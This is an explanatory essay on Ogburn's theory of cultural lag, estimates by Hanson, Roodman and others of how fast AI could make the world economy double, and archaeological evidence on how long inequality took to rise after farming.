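# Cultural lag when economic doubling times shrink from centuries to weeks

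## What is cultural lag, and when have values caught up?

Cultural lag is the delay between a change in a society's material conditions and the matching change in its customs, laws and values. New machines, crops or sources of power can change how people work within a few decades, but the rules and beliefs that suited the old way of working often last longer. The American sociologist William Ogburn (1886–1959) named the idea and first set it out in full in *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922), and it is now standard in sociology textbooks.

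The idea also applies to the future. Some economists expect advanced AI to cut the world economy's doubling time, the time total output takes to double, from decades to months or weeks. To judge whether values could adjust that fast, we first need to define what adjusting would mean. Values here are people's lasting views about what is good, right or worth wanting, as distinct from their laws and habits. Ogburn's theory is the natural place to start, even though he built it mainly on laws and customs.

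### Ogburn's argument

Ogburn used "culture" for everything a society hands down to its children. Part of it is material culture, such as houses, factories, machines, raw materials, manufactured goods and food. He called the ways people adjust to these things the adaptive culture. It includes customs, beliefs, laws and forms of government, but only so far as people have fitted them to material conditions. Rules for handling a technical appliance are wholly adaptive. The family is partly adaptive, because it adjusts to the economy in some ways, but the affection between its members depends rather little on the economy.

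The parts of a culture depend on one another, so a change in one requires changes in others, but they change at different rates. Ogburn thought that in modern times the first change usually comes on the material side. People adopted steam and electricity for comfort, speed or wealth, not to suit a new kind of family or religious doctrine, but steam then changed cities, schools and the position of women. Until the adaptive culture follows, people live under new conditions with rules made for the old ones. Ogburn called this interval a period of maladjustment. He meant only that the old rules, though they still work to some degree, work less well than they once did and less well than new rules would.

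He drew the idea as two lines, one for material conditions and one for the adaptive culture. The material line changes from solid to dotted at point *a*, and the adaptive line does the same later, at point *b*. The distance between *a* and *b* is the lag.

Ogburn's first illustration was American forests. When settlers were few and trees seemed endless, cutting and burning them was sensible because farmers needed the cleared land. Then population and industry grew, and the country went on cutting in the same way. Ogburn dated the start of a serious conservation movement to about 1904. He thought the country had needed one since roughly 1875, when the railways had been built and the West was filling up, so the lag was at least a quarter of a century. He admitted that both dates were hard to fix, because some measures would have made sense soon after colonial days and many private owners in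 1922 were still exploiting their forests in the old way.

### The test: who pays for an industrial accident?

Ogburn wanted more than an illustration, so he studied in detail how the United States dealt with injuries at work. Before measuring the distance from *a* to *b*, he required himself to show that the old rule had suited the old conditions reasonably well, that it suited the new conditions less well than it had suited the old ones, and that the new rule suited the new conditions better than the old rule did.

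Before machine industry, most Americans farmed or made things by hand, and accidents were few. Under the common law of negligence, courts made whoever was at fault pay. Industry brought far more accidents, and as it grew, judges gave employers three strong defences. A worker was held to have accepted the ordinary risks of a job by taking it, so he could recover nothing if one of them injured him. He could also recover nothing if his own carelessness had contributed to the injury or if a fellow worker's negligence had caused it. Legislatures and courts later loosened these defences, mostly around 1900, but injured workers still fared poorly. New York's labour department investigated 902 accidents and found that in 44 per cent of them the injured worker received nothing, not even medical costs. When workers won in court, legal expenses took between 10 and 50 per cent of the award. Workmen's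 compensation replaced this system with fixed payments that industry had to fund regardless of fault.

Ogburn used the spread of state compensation laws to place point *b* within two or three years of 1915. Before 1910 no state had a general compensation law in force, and courts had struck down early attempts in Maryland and Montana. Five states had working laws by the beginning of 1912, 22 by 1915 and 40 by 1920. By the end of 1915 every highly industrial state except Pennsylvania and Delaware had one.

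He had much more trouble with point *a*, because nobody had counted industrial accidents in the early decades. He used measures of industry itself instead.

| Year | People in towns of 8,000 or more | Miles of railway | Pig iron (million long tons) | Coal (million long tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 8.5% | 2,818 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| 1850 | 12.5% | 9,021 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| 1870 | 20.9% | 52,922 | 1.7 | 29.5 |
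| 1910 | 38.8% | 249,992 | 27.3 | 447.9 |

He then estimated the number of work accidents in 1870, when about 3.5 million men and boys worked in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade. In 1913 roughly one such worker in a thousand died in an accident. If the same rate held in 1870, about 3,500 died that year. Later records showed about 30 long disabilities and 100 short ones for each death, which would mean some 100,000 long disabilities and 350,000 short ones a year. Ogburn concluded that 1870 was "hardly too soon" for compensation laws, and that the country had needed them from some time between 1850 and 1870. Counting from then to 1915, he put the lag at about half a century.

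The table shows the weakness. Industry grew steadily and, as Ogburn remarked, the curve has no sharp break, so no year is clearly the one when accidents became numerous enough to require a new law. He extrapolated a death rate back more than forty years. He also gave no threshold, so it is unclear why 1,000 deaths a year would have been too few if 3,500 were enough. The remedy, a compensation plan, did not yet exist either. Germany had one in 1884, and measuring from that year cuts the American lag to about 30 years.

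Later historical work could put the start of the lag even later. In *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, Fishback and Kantor (2000) examined what changed just before the laws passed. Between 1900 and 1911, the number of states that limited employers' defences outside the railways rose from 7 to 23, and state supreme court cases about workplace accidents not involving trains rose from 154 to 490. A growing share of the workforce was in dangerous industries. Employers faced larger and less predictable bills, unions had tired of trying to repair the liability system, and insurers expected to sell more policies, so most groups with a stake in the law stood to gain from it. If this breakdown of the liability system created the need for compensation, point *a* moves to about 1900 and the lag is nearer 15 years than 50. Ogburn could fairly reply that Fishback and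 Kantor explain when a coalition formed, while he was asking when injured workers first needed the law. The length of the lag therefore depends heavily on which question is asked.

In *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*, the legal historian Witt traces the American rule about fellow workers to a Massachusetts railway case of 1842. Negligence law was centuries old, but the defences that made it so hard on workers were products of early industrialisation. So the law adjusted to the railways quite promptly, but in the employers' favour, and an adjustment that suited injured workers came late.

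### Why rules trail machines, and why lags might pile up

Ogburn gave six reasons for expecting delay. Sometimes nobody has thought of a new rule. American cities, for example, kept copying small-town government because they had no better ideas. More often the idea exists but spreads slowly. Most state legislatures met only every two years, and voters had to become familiar with a reform before they would accept it. Society is also divided, so the people who need a change must win it from others who don't need it and may have to pay for it. Ogburn supposed that a nation made up entirely of workers at risk from machines would have passed compensation laws much sooner.

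Institutions and ideas also change more slowly when they are further removed from the technology. A company's organisation changes quickly with its machinery, but city government and general philosophies such as laissez-faire are several steps away. Some customs also depend on more than one part of the culture. The position of women depended on both industry and family life, and when industry changed but the family did not, the family kept the old position in place. His last reason was what he called group valuations. People come to regard an established way of doing things as right, grow attached to it, and press one another to conform.

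Machines face few of these obstacles to the same degree, and Ogburn thought that invention sped itself up. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010), a study of Ogburn's work on technology, explains that an invention combines things that already exist, so the more there are to combine, the more inventions follow. Ogburn compared this to compound interest. He doubted that family organisation or religion accumulates in the same way. Critics have regularly disputed his exponential curve, as Godin notes, but the prediction Ogburn drew from it needs only the weaker premise that material change keeps accelerating.

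Ogburn predicted that cultural lags "will pile up". The number of lags open at any time is roughly the number of new ones per year multiplied by the years each takes to close. If one material change every ten years calls for a new rule, and each rule takes 50 years to arrive, about five rules are overdue at any moment. If such changes come every year and the delay stays at 50 years, about fifty are overdue. A shorter delay would reduce the backlog, and Ogburn wanted society to shorten it, which he saw as a large task for anyone hoping to steer social change. He thought that if the backlog grew large enough, people might clear it wholesale, in what would properly be called a revolution. He did not claim to know that this would happen, and allowed that other forces might limit the process.

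By the 1930s Ogburn also took some comfort in how long inventions took to come into use. Godin quotes a 1937 government report in which he observed that the delay before full use was long enough "to permit time for study and planning". Ogburn and his colleague Colum Gilfillan estimated that the median invention took 33 years from its origin to be ready for commerce.

### The case against the theory

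Sociologists criticised cultural lag from the 1930s onwards, and Ogburn was still defending it in 1957. Much of the problem is the word "maladjustment". A scholar who calls a law maladjusted is saying that it ought to be different, and so takes a side. According to the thesis *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, this was part of the theory's appeal, because it let social scientists look impartial while they took positions on the issues of the day. Osborne criticises the theory more broadly in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*. She argues that Ogburn assumed that a culture is an integrated whole and that change in a certain direction is progress, and that his selection of cases was biased. She concludes that nobody can measure, falsify or replicate his hypothesis.

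Ogburn's own writing supports the complaint. He wrote that it was "not just" for workers to carry the whole cost of accidents. In another example, he argued that craft unions had fallen behind the growth of large corporations, but acknowledged that this was "from this labor point of view". An employer would have judged the case differently. Ogburn also conceded that claims of maladjustment are often "a matter of argument and opinion", and that not every proposed reform is evidence of a lag.

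Ogburn can still make the conditional claim that if injured workers should receive prompt and adequate payment, the American law of 1900 did badly. His test would have found no lag if nine in ten of those New York workers had received fair compensation within a month. So "unfalsifiable" seems too strong for the accident case, at least once the standard is stated. The charge of selection is harder to answer, because Ogburn picked cases in which he already suspected a lag. To learn how common lags are, he would have had to list material changes without regard to what followed, then count in how many cases the rules lagged.

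Better statistics would not fully settle where to place point *a*. As Ogburn noticed, an existing arrangement starts to look late whenever somebody invents a better one, so a lag can come into being in hindsight. In *Cultural lag*, the economists Brinkman and Brinkman (1997) review the arguments for and against the concept and quote a critic for whom a theory with "lags" in it "can be reconciled with virtually any configuration". Following Ogburn, they answer that cultural lag is a theory as well as a term, because it asserts a relationship between two things that change.

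I think many historians would say that comparing countries is a better defence than refining *a* in any way, and Ogburn had the material to do so. Germany and Austria passed compensation acts in the 1880s, Britain and France followed in the 1890s, and the United States was the last of the larger western nations to pass them.

Measuring this kind of gap between countries with similar factories does not require deciding when accidents became too numerous. But the gap shows only how late one country was relative to another, so this method would miss a lag that all of them shared.

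Other critics objected that ideas sometimes change first. Ogburn had acknowledged this in 1922, citing religious taboos that changed what people ate and beliefs that changed how they built. He later widened the definition, so that a lag occurs whenever one of two connected parts of culture changes earlier or further than the other and they fit less well as a result. *Cultural Lag*, a later paper by Brinkman and Brinkman on the economist Thorstein Veblen's tradition, quotes Ogburn's remark that the leading variable may be "technological, economic, ideological, or anything else". It also cites the sociologist C. Wright Mills, who argued that technology can lag when entrenched interests control the patents.

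These concessions defend the theory against the charge of technological determinism, but if either material or non-material culture can change first, no sequence of events can count against the theory. The narrower 1922 version is the one worth testing. It holds that in modern societies most of the initial changes are material.

In *Social Change*, his 1924 review of the book, the social psychologist Allport raised a different problem. He thought the chapter on lag brilliant and convincing, but he denied that culture could cause anything apart from the people who carry it. He imagined an older generation that left its children all its machines and formulae but taught them nothing. The children would work out some of the uses by trial and error, and much would be lost. He argued that when an old custom clashes with a new machine, the clash is between habits in individual people, and a law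 of cultural lag describes the delay without explaining it. Allport thought Ogburn might accept a restatement in terms of habit. This matters for values because any limit on how fast they change must come from how people learn, teach and replace one another.

### From laws to values

Point *b* has a definite date when a legislature replaces a law, but for values it is a matter of degree because millions of people hold them with different strength. Somebody has to decide how many people must change their minds, and by how much, before the change counts as complete.

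A new law also doesn't show that values have changed. Witt describes how the old accident law drew on a nineteenth-century belief in the moral worth of work, in which a good worker was vigilant and took responsibility for himself. The Unitarian minister William Ellery Channing held that the dangers of economic life trained people's moral faculties. Compensation regardless of fault conflicted with this outlook, and skilled workers accepted it hesitantly. According to Fishback and Kantor, employers, unions and insurers could all back the new law because they expected to gain from it. None of them needed to think differently about responsibility. The change in the law in 1915 therefore doesn't establish when values changed, if they did.

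Some values may not need to adjust. Ogburn held that art and much of religion serve needs of their own, and he did not expect them to follow technology. A belief that has outlived several economic systems is therefore not necessarily lagging. Anyone who calls it lagging has to show that it was fitted to the old conditions.

The hardest problem is choosing a standard for when values have caught up. Ogburn could judge accident law by a value, fairness to injured workers. When the value itself is in question, judging it requires some other measure, and the choice of measure affects the answer. The Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn*, a memorial essay, describes maladjustment as setting off forces that push toward "a new equilibrium", with new lags appearing as old ones close. Equilibrium can mean three things here.

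Values have functional fit when they let people live and work well under current conditions. This is closest to what Ogburn meant by adjustment. This definition still involves the value judgement his critics objected to, because someone has to decide what living well means. The evidence would be outcomes such as health, safety, income and people's satisfaction with their lives.

Values have selective fit when the groups that hold them persist and spread, even if the values make people in those groups miserable. The evidence for selective fit is births, conversions, migration and survival.

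Values have settled when they stop changing in any consistent direction, whether or not they fit current conditions. Researchers could detect this with repeated surveys, without judging which values are good, though they might mistake a pause of a few years for the end of the change.

One of Ogburn's examples is a preference that, by his reckoning, stayed settled after it had lost its functional fit. The Hopi of Arizona lived on top of steep mesas, several hundred feet above their springs. Ogburn thought they had probably chosen the height for defence against raiding neighbours. While the raids lasted, the preference for high ground would have had selective fit, since villages on the plain were easier to destroy, and functional fit too, if safety was worth the climb. The raids ended in the 1860s, but for about half a century most Hopi stayed where they were, and women kept carrying heavy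 jars of water up the slope each day. By the time Ogburn wrote, some families had begun to move down, towards the trading stores and the government schools. Selective fit after the raids is harder to judge, because the villages survived at the top and could presumably have survived at the bottom. Ogburn counted only labour and convenience, so if the Hopi also valued the mesa tops for their own sake, the case for a lag is weaker than he supposed.

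## How fast have economies doubled, and how fast might they double with AI?

A lag matters more when the economy changes more during it. Ogburn put the delay in American accident law at about half a century. An economy that doubles every 900 years, roughly the pace of the farming era, grows by only 4 per cent in that time, so a 50-year-old rule would still suit it fairly well. At the pace of the late twentieth century, world output grows about tenfold over the same period. We need some idea of how fast an economy run largely by AI could double to judge what such a delay would mean there.

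### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson treats the history of world output as a few long periods, which he calls growth modes. Within each mode, output doubles at a roughly constant pace, far faster than in the mode before.

Nobody recorded world output before modern times, so Hanson relied on a series that the economic historian Brad De Long had worked out from population estimates. De Long assumed that when people live near subsistence, population growth shows roughly how much each person produces. Hanson replaced De Long's oldest figures, which came from a single forty-year-old source, with newer estimates of about ten thousand people around 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC. The resulting series had 54 data points covering two million years.

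He fitted two equations to them. One is a simple sum of several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate. A quantity that starts out too small to notice can eventually overtake the others if it grows faster. This equation needed four terms to fit well, and one of them, with a doubling time of 58 years, matched no obvious period of history. Hanson suspected that this term was needed only because a simple sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt.

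His second equation, the flexible fit, lets the data decide how abrupt each change was. It combines an old mode *x* and a new mode *y* as

(*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*).

When *a* is 1, this is the simple sum. A larger *a* makes the switch sharper, and an *a* close to zero makes it very gradual. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming, a sharp switch, which makes sense if the two ways of life competed for the same land and labour. For the change from farming to industry he estimated 0.094, a very gradual switch. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industry supplied farms with better technology, so each helped the other grow.

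| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Doubling time, flexible fit |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| No clear counterpart | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The two equations describe the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent. Hanson preferred the flexible one.

### Why 6.3 years, when output was doubling in about 15?

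The economy would approach a doubling time of 6.3 years only if the industrial mode took over completely, which is why the figure is so much shorter than the roughly 15 years world output took to double when Hanson wrote. Under the flexible fit, growth is a weighted average of the farming and industrial rates, and the weights shift very slowly because *a* is so small. The two modes have equal weight in 2020. Since the farming rate is close to zero, growth that year should be about half the full industrial rate, for a doubling time of about 12.5 years. The same equation gives about 14 years for 2000 and 18 for 1960, and it doesn't reach 7 years until the 2230s.

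Hanson's popular 2004 account, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, accordingly described the transition to industry as unfinished. David Roodman's *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) reports that world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, whereas Hanson's equation implies about 2.7-fold growth in those years. Nobody has yet seen the world economy double in 6.3 years, and if anything, growth has been moving away from that pace.

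### From years to weeks

Hanson then used earlier jumps in growth to estimate how fast a further mode might be. In the flexible fit, farming output doubled about 250 times as fast as foraging output, and industrial output about 140 times as fast as farming output. Before human history, the largest animal brains doubled in size roughly every 34 million years, and foragers' output doubled about 150 times as fast as that. If the next jump resembles one of these three, the doubling time would fall from 6.3 years to 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

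Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". It is less precise than it looks, because it rests on three ratios, one of which compares brain volume with economic output. It also depends on the 6.3 years. Starting instead from the 15 years that people had actually observed, and adjusting the last ratio to match, gives a range of about three weeks to three months. The simple sum gives an even wider range, with a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years, because its more recent jumps are small. The two equations' average errors differ by only a tenth of a percentage point, yet depending on which is used, the next economy might double in two weeks or in four years.

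The date of the change is harder to estimate than its speed. Hanson refitted both equations to the data up to 1900 and compared their forecasts with what followed. World output grew 37-fold in the twentieth century. The simple sum forecast 35-fold growth. The flexible fit forecast only 22-fold, because it placed the arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020, but its industrial doubling time of 6.4 years was almost the same as with the full data. When Hanson assumed that the industrial mode would bring as much growth as farming or foraging had, the flexible fit dated the next transition to 1976 or 1996. Other assumptions gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

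Doublings per generation are more useful than doubling times for comparing an economy with the people who live in it. The figures below assume a generation of 25 years.

| Economy | Doubling time | Doublings per generation |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 0.0001 |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.03 |
| Recent world economy | 15 years | 1.7 |
| Industry at Hanson's full pace | 6.3 years | 4 |
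| Yearly doubling | 1 year | 25 |
| Monthly doubling | 1 month | 300 |
| Hanson's fastest case | 1.3 weeks | 1,000 |

A farmer's child inherited an economy about 2 per cent larger than the one the farmer was born into. If an economy doubles 1.7 times in a generation, a child inherits one about three times as large as the one the parent was born into.

No economy could keep doubling every month for a 25-year generation. Those 300 doublings would multiply output by about 10^90, and the observable universe holds only around 10^80 atoms. World output doubled between seven and ten times during each of Hanson's earlier growth modes, and monthly doubling would produce that much growth in less than a year. Hanson pointed out that even a mode with a "slow" doubling time of two years would last only forty years if it ran for twenty doublings. Still faster modes might follow, but he thought it very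 likely that growth would then reach physical limits within a few decades at most.

### Did growth really come in steps?

Hanson's extrapolation assumes that growth jumped from one steady pace to another. A rival view is that growth has been speeding up all along. Roodman models this with a single equation in which the growth rate equals *s* × *y*^*B*, where *y* is world output and *s* is a constant. Output doubles at a steady pace if *B* is zero, but a larger economy grows faster if *B* is above zero. Roodman estimates *B* at 0.55 from data going back to 10,000 BC, so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then fit into a finite time, and output in his equation becomes infinite around 2047.

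That can't happen, as Roodman knows. He describes how Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population in 1960 and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the prediction was wrong. Roodman takes his own result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or it might collapse.

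Roodman's objections to Hanson are mainly technical. In a reply to a critic of such models, he points out that Hanson, like nearly everyone else in the field, never specified how random shocks enter the data, so there is no strict way to say whether his modes fit better than a rival curve. Roodman also hasn't seen a compact theory of why growth should come in episodes. Hanson's logic has an odd implication too, which is that the mode after next could arrive within days and the economy could then double in seconds. But Roodman's smooth curve, when fitted to the data up to 1700, gives only about a one in ten chance of output as high as the world had reached by 1820. He concedes that growth may well have come in bursts, and he takes seriously the possibility that there will be no more.

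He was answering a critic, Ben Garfinkel, whose *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) found the premodern figures "mostly extremely unreliable". The standard population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to derive from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades before economists took them up. Hanson's series draws on the same estimates. Garfinkel was confident that growth accelerated around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend. He was mainly arguing against the smooth curve, and he called Hanson's series of modes the neatest alternative to it. But he thought it more likely that growth before industry followed no clear pattern and stayed below some rough ceiling.

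Errors in the ancient data affect Hanson's estimate of "weeks" less than one might expect. If farming economies doubled every 500 years, a repeat of the jump from farming to industry would cut the doubling time to about four weeks, and if they doubled every 2,000 years, to about one. The assumption that there will be another jump of similar size is weaker, because it rests on only two economic transitions, one of them barely documented. The case for much faster growth therefore needs an explanation of what would cause it.

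### How AI could speed up growth

A factory owner can reinvest profits in more machines but cannot manufacture more workers. If the number of machines doubles while the workforce stays the same, output less than doubles, and each further round of investment adds less. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, this limit would disappear. Doubling the machines would double output, and the economy would grow as fast as machines could build more machines. Trammell and Korinek, who reviewed the economics of full automation, find that in many models automating production is enough by itself to raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

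*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the research side more closely, using two feedback loops. In the technological loop, better AI helps researchers improve software and chips, which makes AI better again. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more computers. Diminishing returns weaken both loops because new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. If the loops are stronger than the diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, meaning that the growth rate keeps rising, as it does in Roodman's equation when *B* is above zero.

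Which side wins depends on labour's share of income, how quickly research runs into diminishing returns, and the share of tasks that AI performs. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column by Davidson and colleagues, puts the threshold for explosive growth at 13 per cent of tasks if AI takes over the same share in every sector. At 8 per cent, the long-run growth rate doubles. Automating a task in chip research counts about ten times as much as automating one in making final goods. In one illustrative calculation, AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks elsewhere, and output goes to infinity within six years. Close to the threshold, the same process could take many decades.

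Infinity here only marks the point where the model stops describing anything real. To estimate an actual speed, we need to look at how fast machines could build machines. *The industrial explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, sketches three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, and physical output rises to roughly ten times today's level. This estimate assumes that workers become twice as productive, organisations are run three times as well and twice as many people work in manual jobs. In the second, robots replace the manual workers, and robot factories copy themselves about once a year. In the third, very small machines assemble products at scales close to the limits of physics. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, so even the second stage would be a sixfold acceleration.

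The yearly figure has some independent support. Economists' input-output tables record how much each industry buys from the others, including goods such as steel, power and machinery. By setting the cost of labour to zero, economists can use the tables to estimate how quickly the whole system could reproduce itself. *How fast is post AGI growth*, a Forethought interview about this work, puts the answer at roughly one doubling a year, even with heavy regulation. In another Forethought interview, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss a case for weekly doubling and the limits that natural resources might set. Davidson works at Forethought, so these estimates and the 2026 model don't come from entirely separate groups.

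If output doubled every year, it would double 25 times per generation, about fifteen times the recent number but far fewer than 300. The more extreme forecasts, with doubling times of months or weeks, depend either on Hanson's ratios or on manufacturing technology that doesn't exist yet. An earlier report by Davidson (2021), *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, counted growth above 30 per cent a year as explosive. At 30 per cent, output doubles in a little over two and a half years.

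### What could hold growth back

The 13 per cent threshold is low partly because of a simplification that Davidson and colleagues acknowledge. In their basic model, plentiful AI work can make up for scarce human work without limit. If production consists of two equally important kinds of task, and AI makes one kind a hundred times more plentiful, output in this model rises tenfold and keeps rising as AI improves. But if the two kinds of task are poor substitutes, as surgery and nursing are, the human tasks become a bottleneck. In a common version of this case, output can never more than double, however plentiful the automated tasks become.

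Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argued in a 2026 paper that weak links of this sort would tame the growth explosion. Davidson and colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter, but argue that growth can still explode if AI keeps taking over the bottleneck tasks fast enough. So the disagreement is about how quickly the number of tasks that only people can do will shrink, and whether any will remain. Some might remain because people insist on dealing with a person, or because voters and regulators want people to do them.

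Research may have its own bottleneck, because many experiments have to wait for the results of others. A million copies of an AI researcher help only if there are a million useful things to try at once. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* therefore disputes the assumption in standard growth models that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion. It concludes that this constraint could delay a technological explosion, but that automated research would still probably lead to one.

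*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) questions economists' usual assumption that productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour and capital, grows by a steady percentage each year. Across many countries and periods, the paper finds that productivity grows by a steady amount instead. If productivity stands at 100 and gains one unit a year, it takes 100 years to double and then another 200 to double again. Percentage growth slows as the level rises, which is the opposite of Roodman's pattern. This is good evidence that human researchers have not been producing explosive growth. It is weaker evidence about AI, because every economy in the sample depended on human researchers, and the case for faster growth is that AI will end that dependence.

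### Where growth stands in late 2026

American economic growth has not been explosive so far. Output grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second (Rainey 2026, *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*). At the higher rate, the economy would double in about 21 years, and at the lower rate in about 32.

AI has added to this growth mainly by raising demand, through the building of data centres and a boom in share prices. The economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated in November how much the building of data centres had added to American output. He entered the spending above its earlier trend, which had reached 1.3 per cent of GDP, into the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy. GDP came out only about 0.3 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. The effect was small mainly because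 about three-quarters of the spending went on imports, chiefly computers, which don't count towards American output. Including the accompanying stock market boom raises the figure to about 0.6 per cent. These are one-off gains in the level of output, and 0.3 per cent is worth some six weeks of growth at recent rates. Revised data from later that month are consistent with his estimate. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) reports that AI investment and AI-related imports in the third quarter were both larger than first reported, and that they roughly offset each other in the growth accounts.

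Furman left out any gains from using AI, which is where an effect would appear according to the growth models. He thinks productivity has begun to benefit, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues on the Federal Reserve staff similarly describe small effects on productivity so far, and attribute its recent pickup to causes that probably predate generative AI.

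Ordinary growth today is only modest evidence against much faster growth later. On Hanson's account, a new mode begins as a small, fast-growing part of the old economy and has little effect on total output until late. A sector that makes up 1 per cent of output and doubles every year adds one percentage point to growth, which is easy to confuse with a good year, but after seven years it would be larger than the whole economy is now.

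AI computing could be such a sector. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. But Hanson also warned that fast-growing processes nearly always slow down once the size of the surrounding economy limits them. When he wrote, computer hardware had been doubling every one or two years for decades without raising the rest of the economy's growth to the same rate. There are signs of such limits now. Carollo and colleagues find that prices have risen for memory chips and other data-centre inputs, and Rainey reports that data-centre investment has crowded out home building.

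## How long did values take to adjust to farming?

Farming was the first of the two economic transitions in Hanson's series, and the earliest for which anyone can try to measure a lag in values. Most of the foraging peoples whom anthropologists have lived with share large game widely, mock boasters and resist anyone who tries to give orders. By about 3000 BC many farmers in Mesopotamia lived under rulers, and deference to rank later became ordinary across most of the farming world. Views about equality, property and obedience must have changed somewhere in between. The first farmers couldn't write, so archaeologists have to infer their values from the things they left behind.

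### What houses and graves can show

Archaeologists rely most on house sizes to measure inequality. Houses survive in large numbers in many parts of the world, and a household needs resources over many years to build and maintain a big one. Archaeologists compare the floor areas of houses occupied at about the same time and summarise the differences in a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all the houses are the same size and close to 1 if one household has nearly all the space. *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality*, which compares ancient houses with modern property data, finds that differences in floor area track differences in income and understate differences in wealth.

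House size is an imperfect measure of inequality, because a big house may just hold a big family and some societies rank people without giving their leaders bigger houses. *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions* (Kerig, Crema and colleagues, 2025) describes New Guinea societies in which "big men" gained power by collecting pigs and shells and then giving them away, so an archaeologist who measured only houses would miss these leaders.

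Graves are harder to interpret because mourners choose what to put in them, often before an audience. A bare grave may reflect equality or a rule against showing off. The location of food stores is better evidence of who controlled the food. At Jerf el Ahmar in Syria, villagers first kept their cereals in shared underground buildings, but the last shared building had no storage. Temples show that many people worked together, but not what they thought their gods demanded. At Göbekli Tepe in south-eastern Turkey, people raised huge carved pillars from about 9500 BC while still living on wild plants and game.

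All of this evidence concerns behaviour. A rise in inequality, like the American compensation laws of the 1910s, marks when practice changed. It shows at most that people's objections no longer prevented the change, and many people may have gone on objecting.

### From the first crops to the first states

The record is fullest for western Eurasia. *The Origins of Enduring Economic Inequality* (Bowles and Fochesato, 2024) compiles 185 estimates of inequality there, based on houses, storage, land and grave goods. Most of the dates below come from that survey.

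| Change in western Asia | Approximate date | Years after 9700 BC |
|---|---|---|
| The Neolithic begins, and people start to cultivate wild cereals | 9700 BC | – |
| Households begin to store and cook food separately | 8700–7500 BC | 1,000–2,200 |
| Households at Çatalhöyük begin to keep their own flocks | after 6500 BC | 3,200 |
| Plough animals become common | 3500 BC | 6,200 |
| High inequality becomes lasting | from 3300 BC | 6,400 |
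| The first centralised states | 3000 BC | 6,700 |

Bowles and Fochesato use "lasting inequality" to mean that large differences between households persisted, even if different families were rich at different times. They put the delay between farming and lasting inequality at four millennia or more. This is a cautious figure, since people grew wild cereals long before domesticated crops fed them. They also note that class divisions came before states, in some places by centuries, so rulers with armies can't be why farmers first accepted inequality.

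Researchers can use house sizes to compare inequality across the world. An early study of this kind, *Greater post-Neolithic wealth disparities in Eurasia than in North America and Mesoamerica* (Kohler, Smith and colleagues, 2017), found that inequality generally rose after people domesticated plants and animals. The study covered 63 sites or groups of sites, according to the University of Hawaii's *Economic inequality across the ages* (2017). Hunter-gatherers had a median Gini of 0.17, and the highest figure in the ancient Old World was 0.59.

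Eight years later, Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) reported a larger dataset in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, with measurements of 47,019 houses at 1,173 sites. They dated each site by the number of years since farming had become common in its area, so sites in Mexico and Mesopotamia can be compared on the same timescale.

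| Time since farming became common locally | Sites | Average Gini |
|---|---|---|
| Before farming, or no farming | 121 | 0.22 |
| 0–1,500 years | 367 | 0.25 |
| 1,500–3,000 years | 335 | 0.33 |
| 3,000–4,500 years | 241 | 0.34 |
| More than 4,500 years | 103 | 0.37 |

Inequality barely changed for the first 1,500 years. Nearly all of the later increase happened in settlements that belonged to a hierarchy, such as a town with villages under it. Small independent farming villages stayed at about 0.25 throughout. The table doesn't follow one group of societies through time, since about a third of the sites in the third row are in Mexico and about two-thirds of those in the fourth are in Britain.

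Kerig and colleagues, using the same database, compared inequality in the 2,000 years before and after the arrival of crops, herds and plough animals. They found no clear change after any of the three. They had too few sites to tell in some regions, such as the Andes, but enough in western Asia, where the change seems to have been close to zero.

The two delays measure different changes. Kohler and colleagues looked for the first marked increase in inequality after farming was established, which took more than one millennium worldwide. Bowles and Fochesato looked for lasting inequality as high as in later states, which took more than four millennia in western Eurasia.

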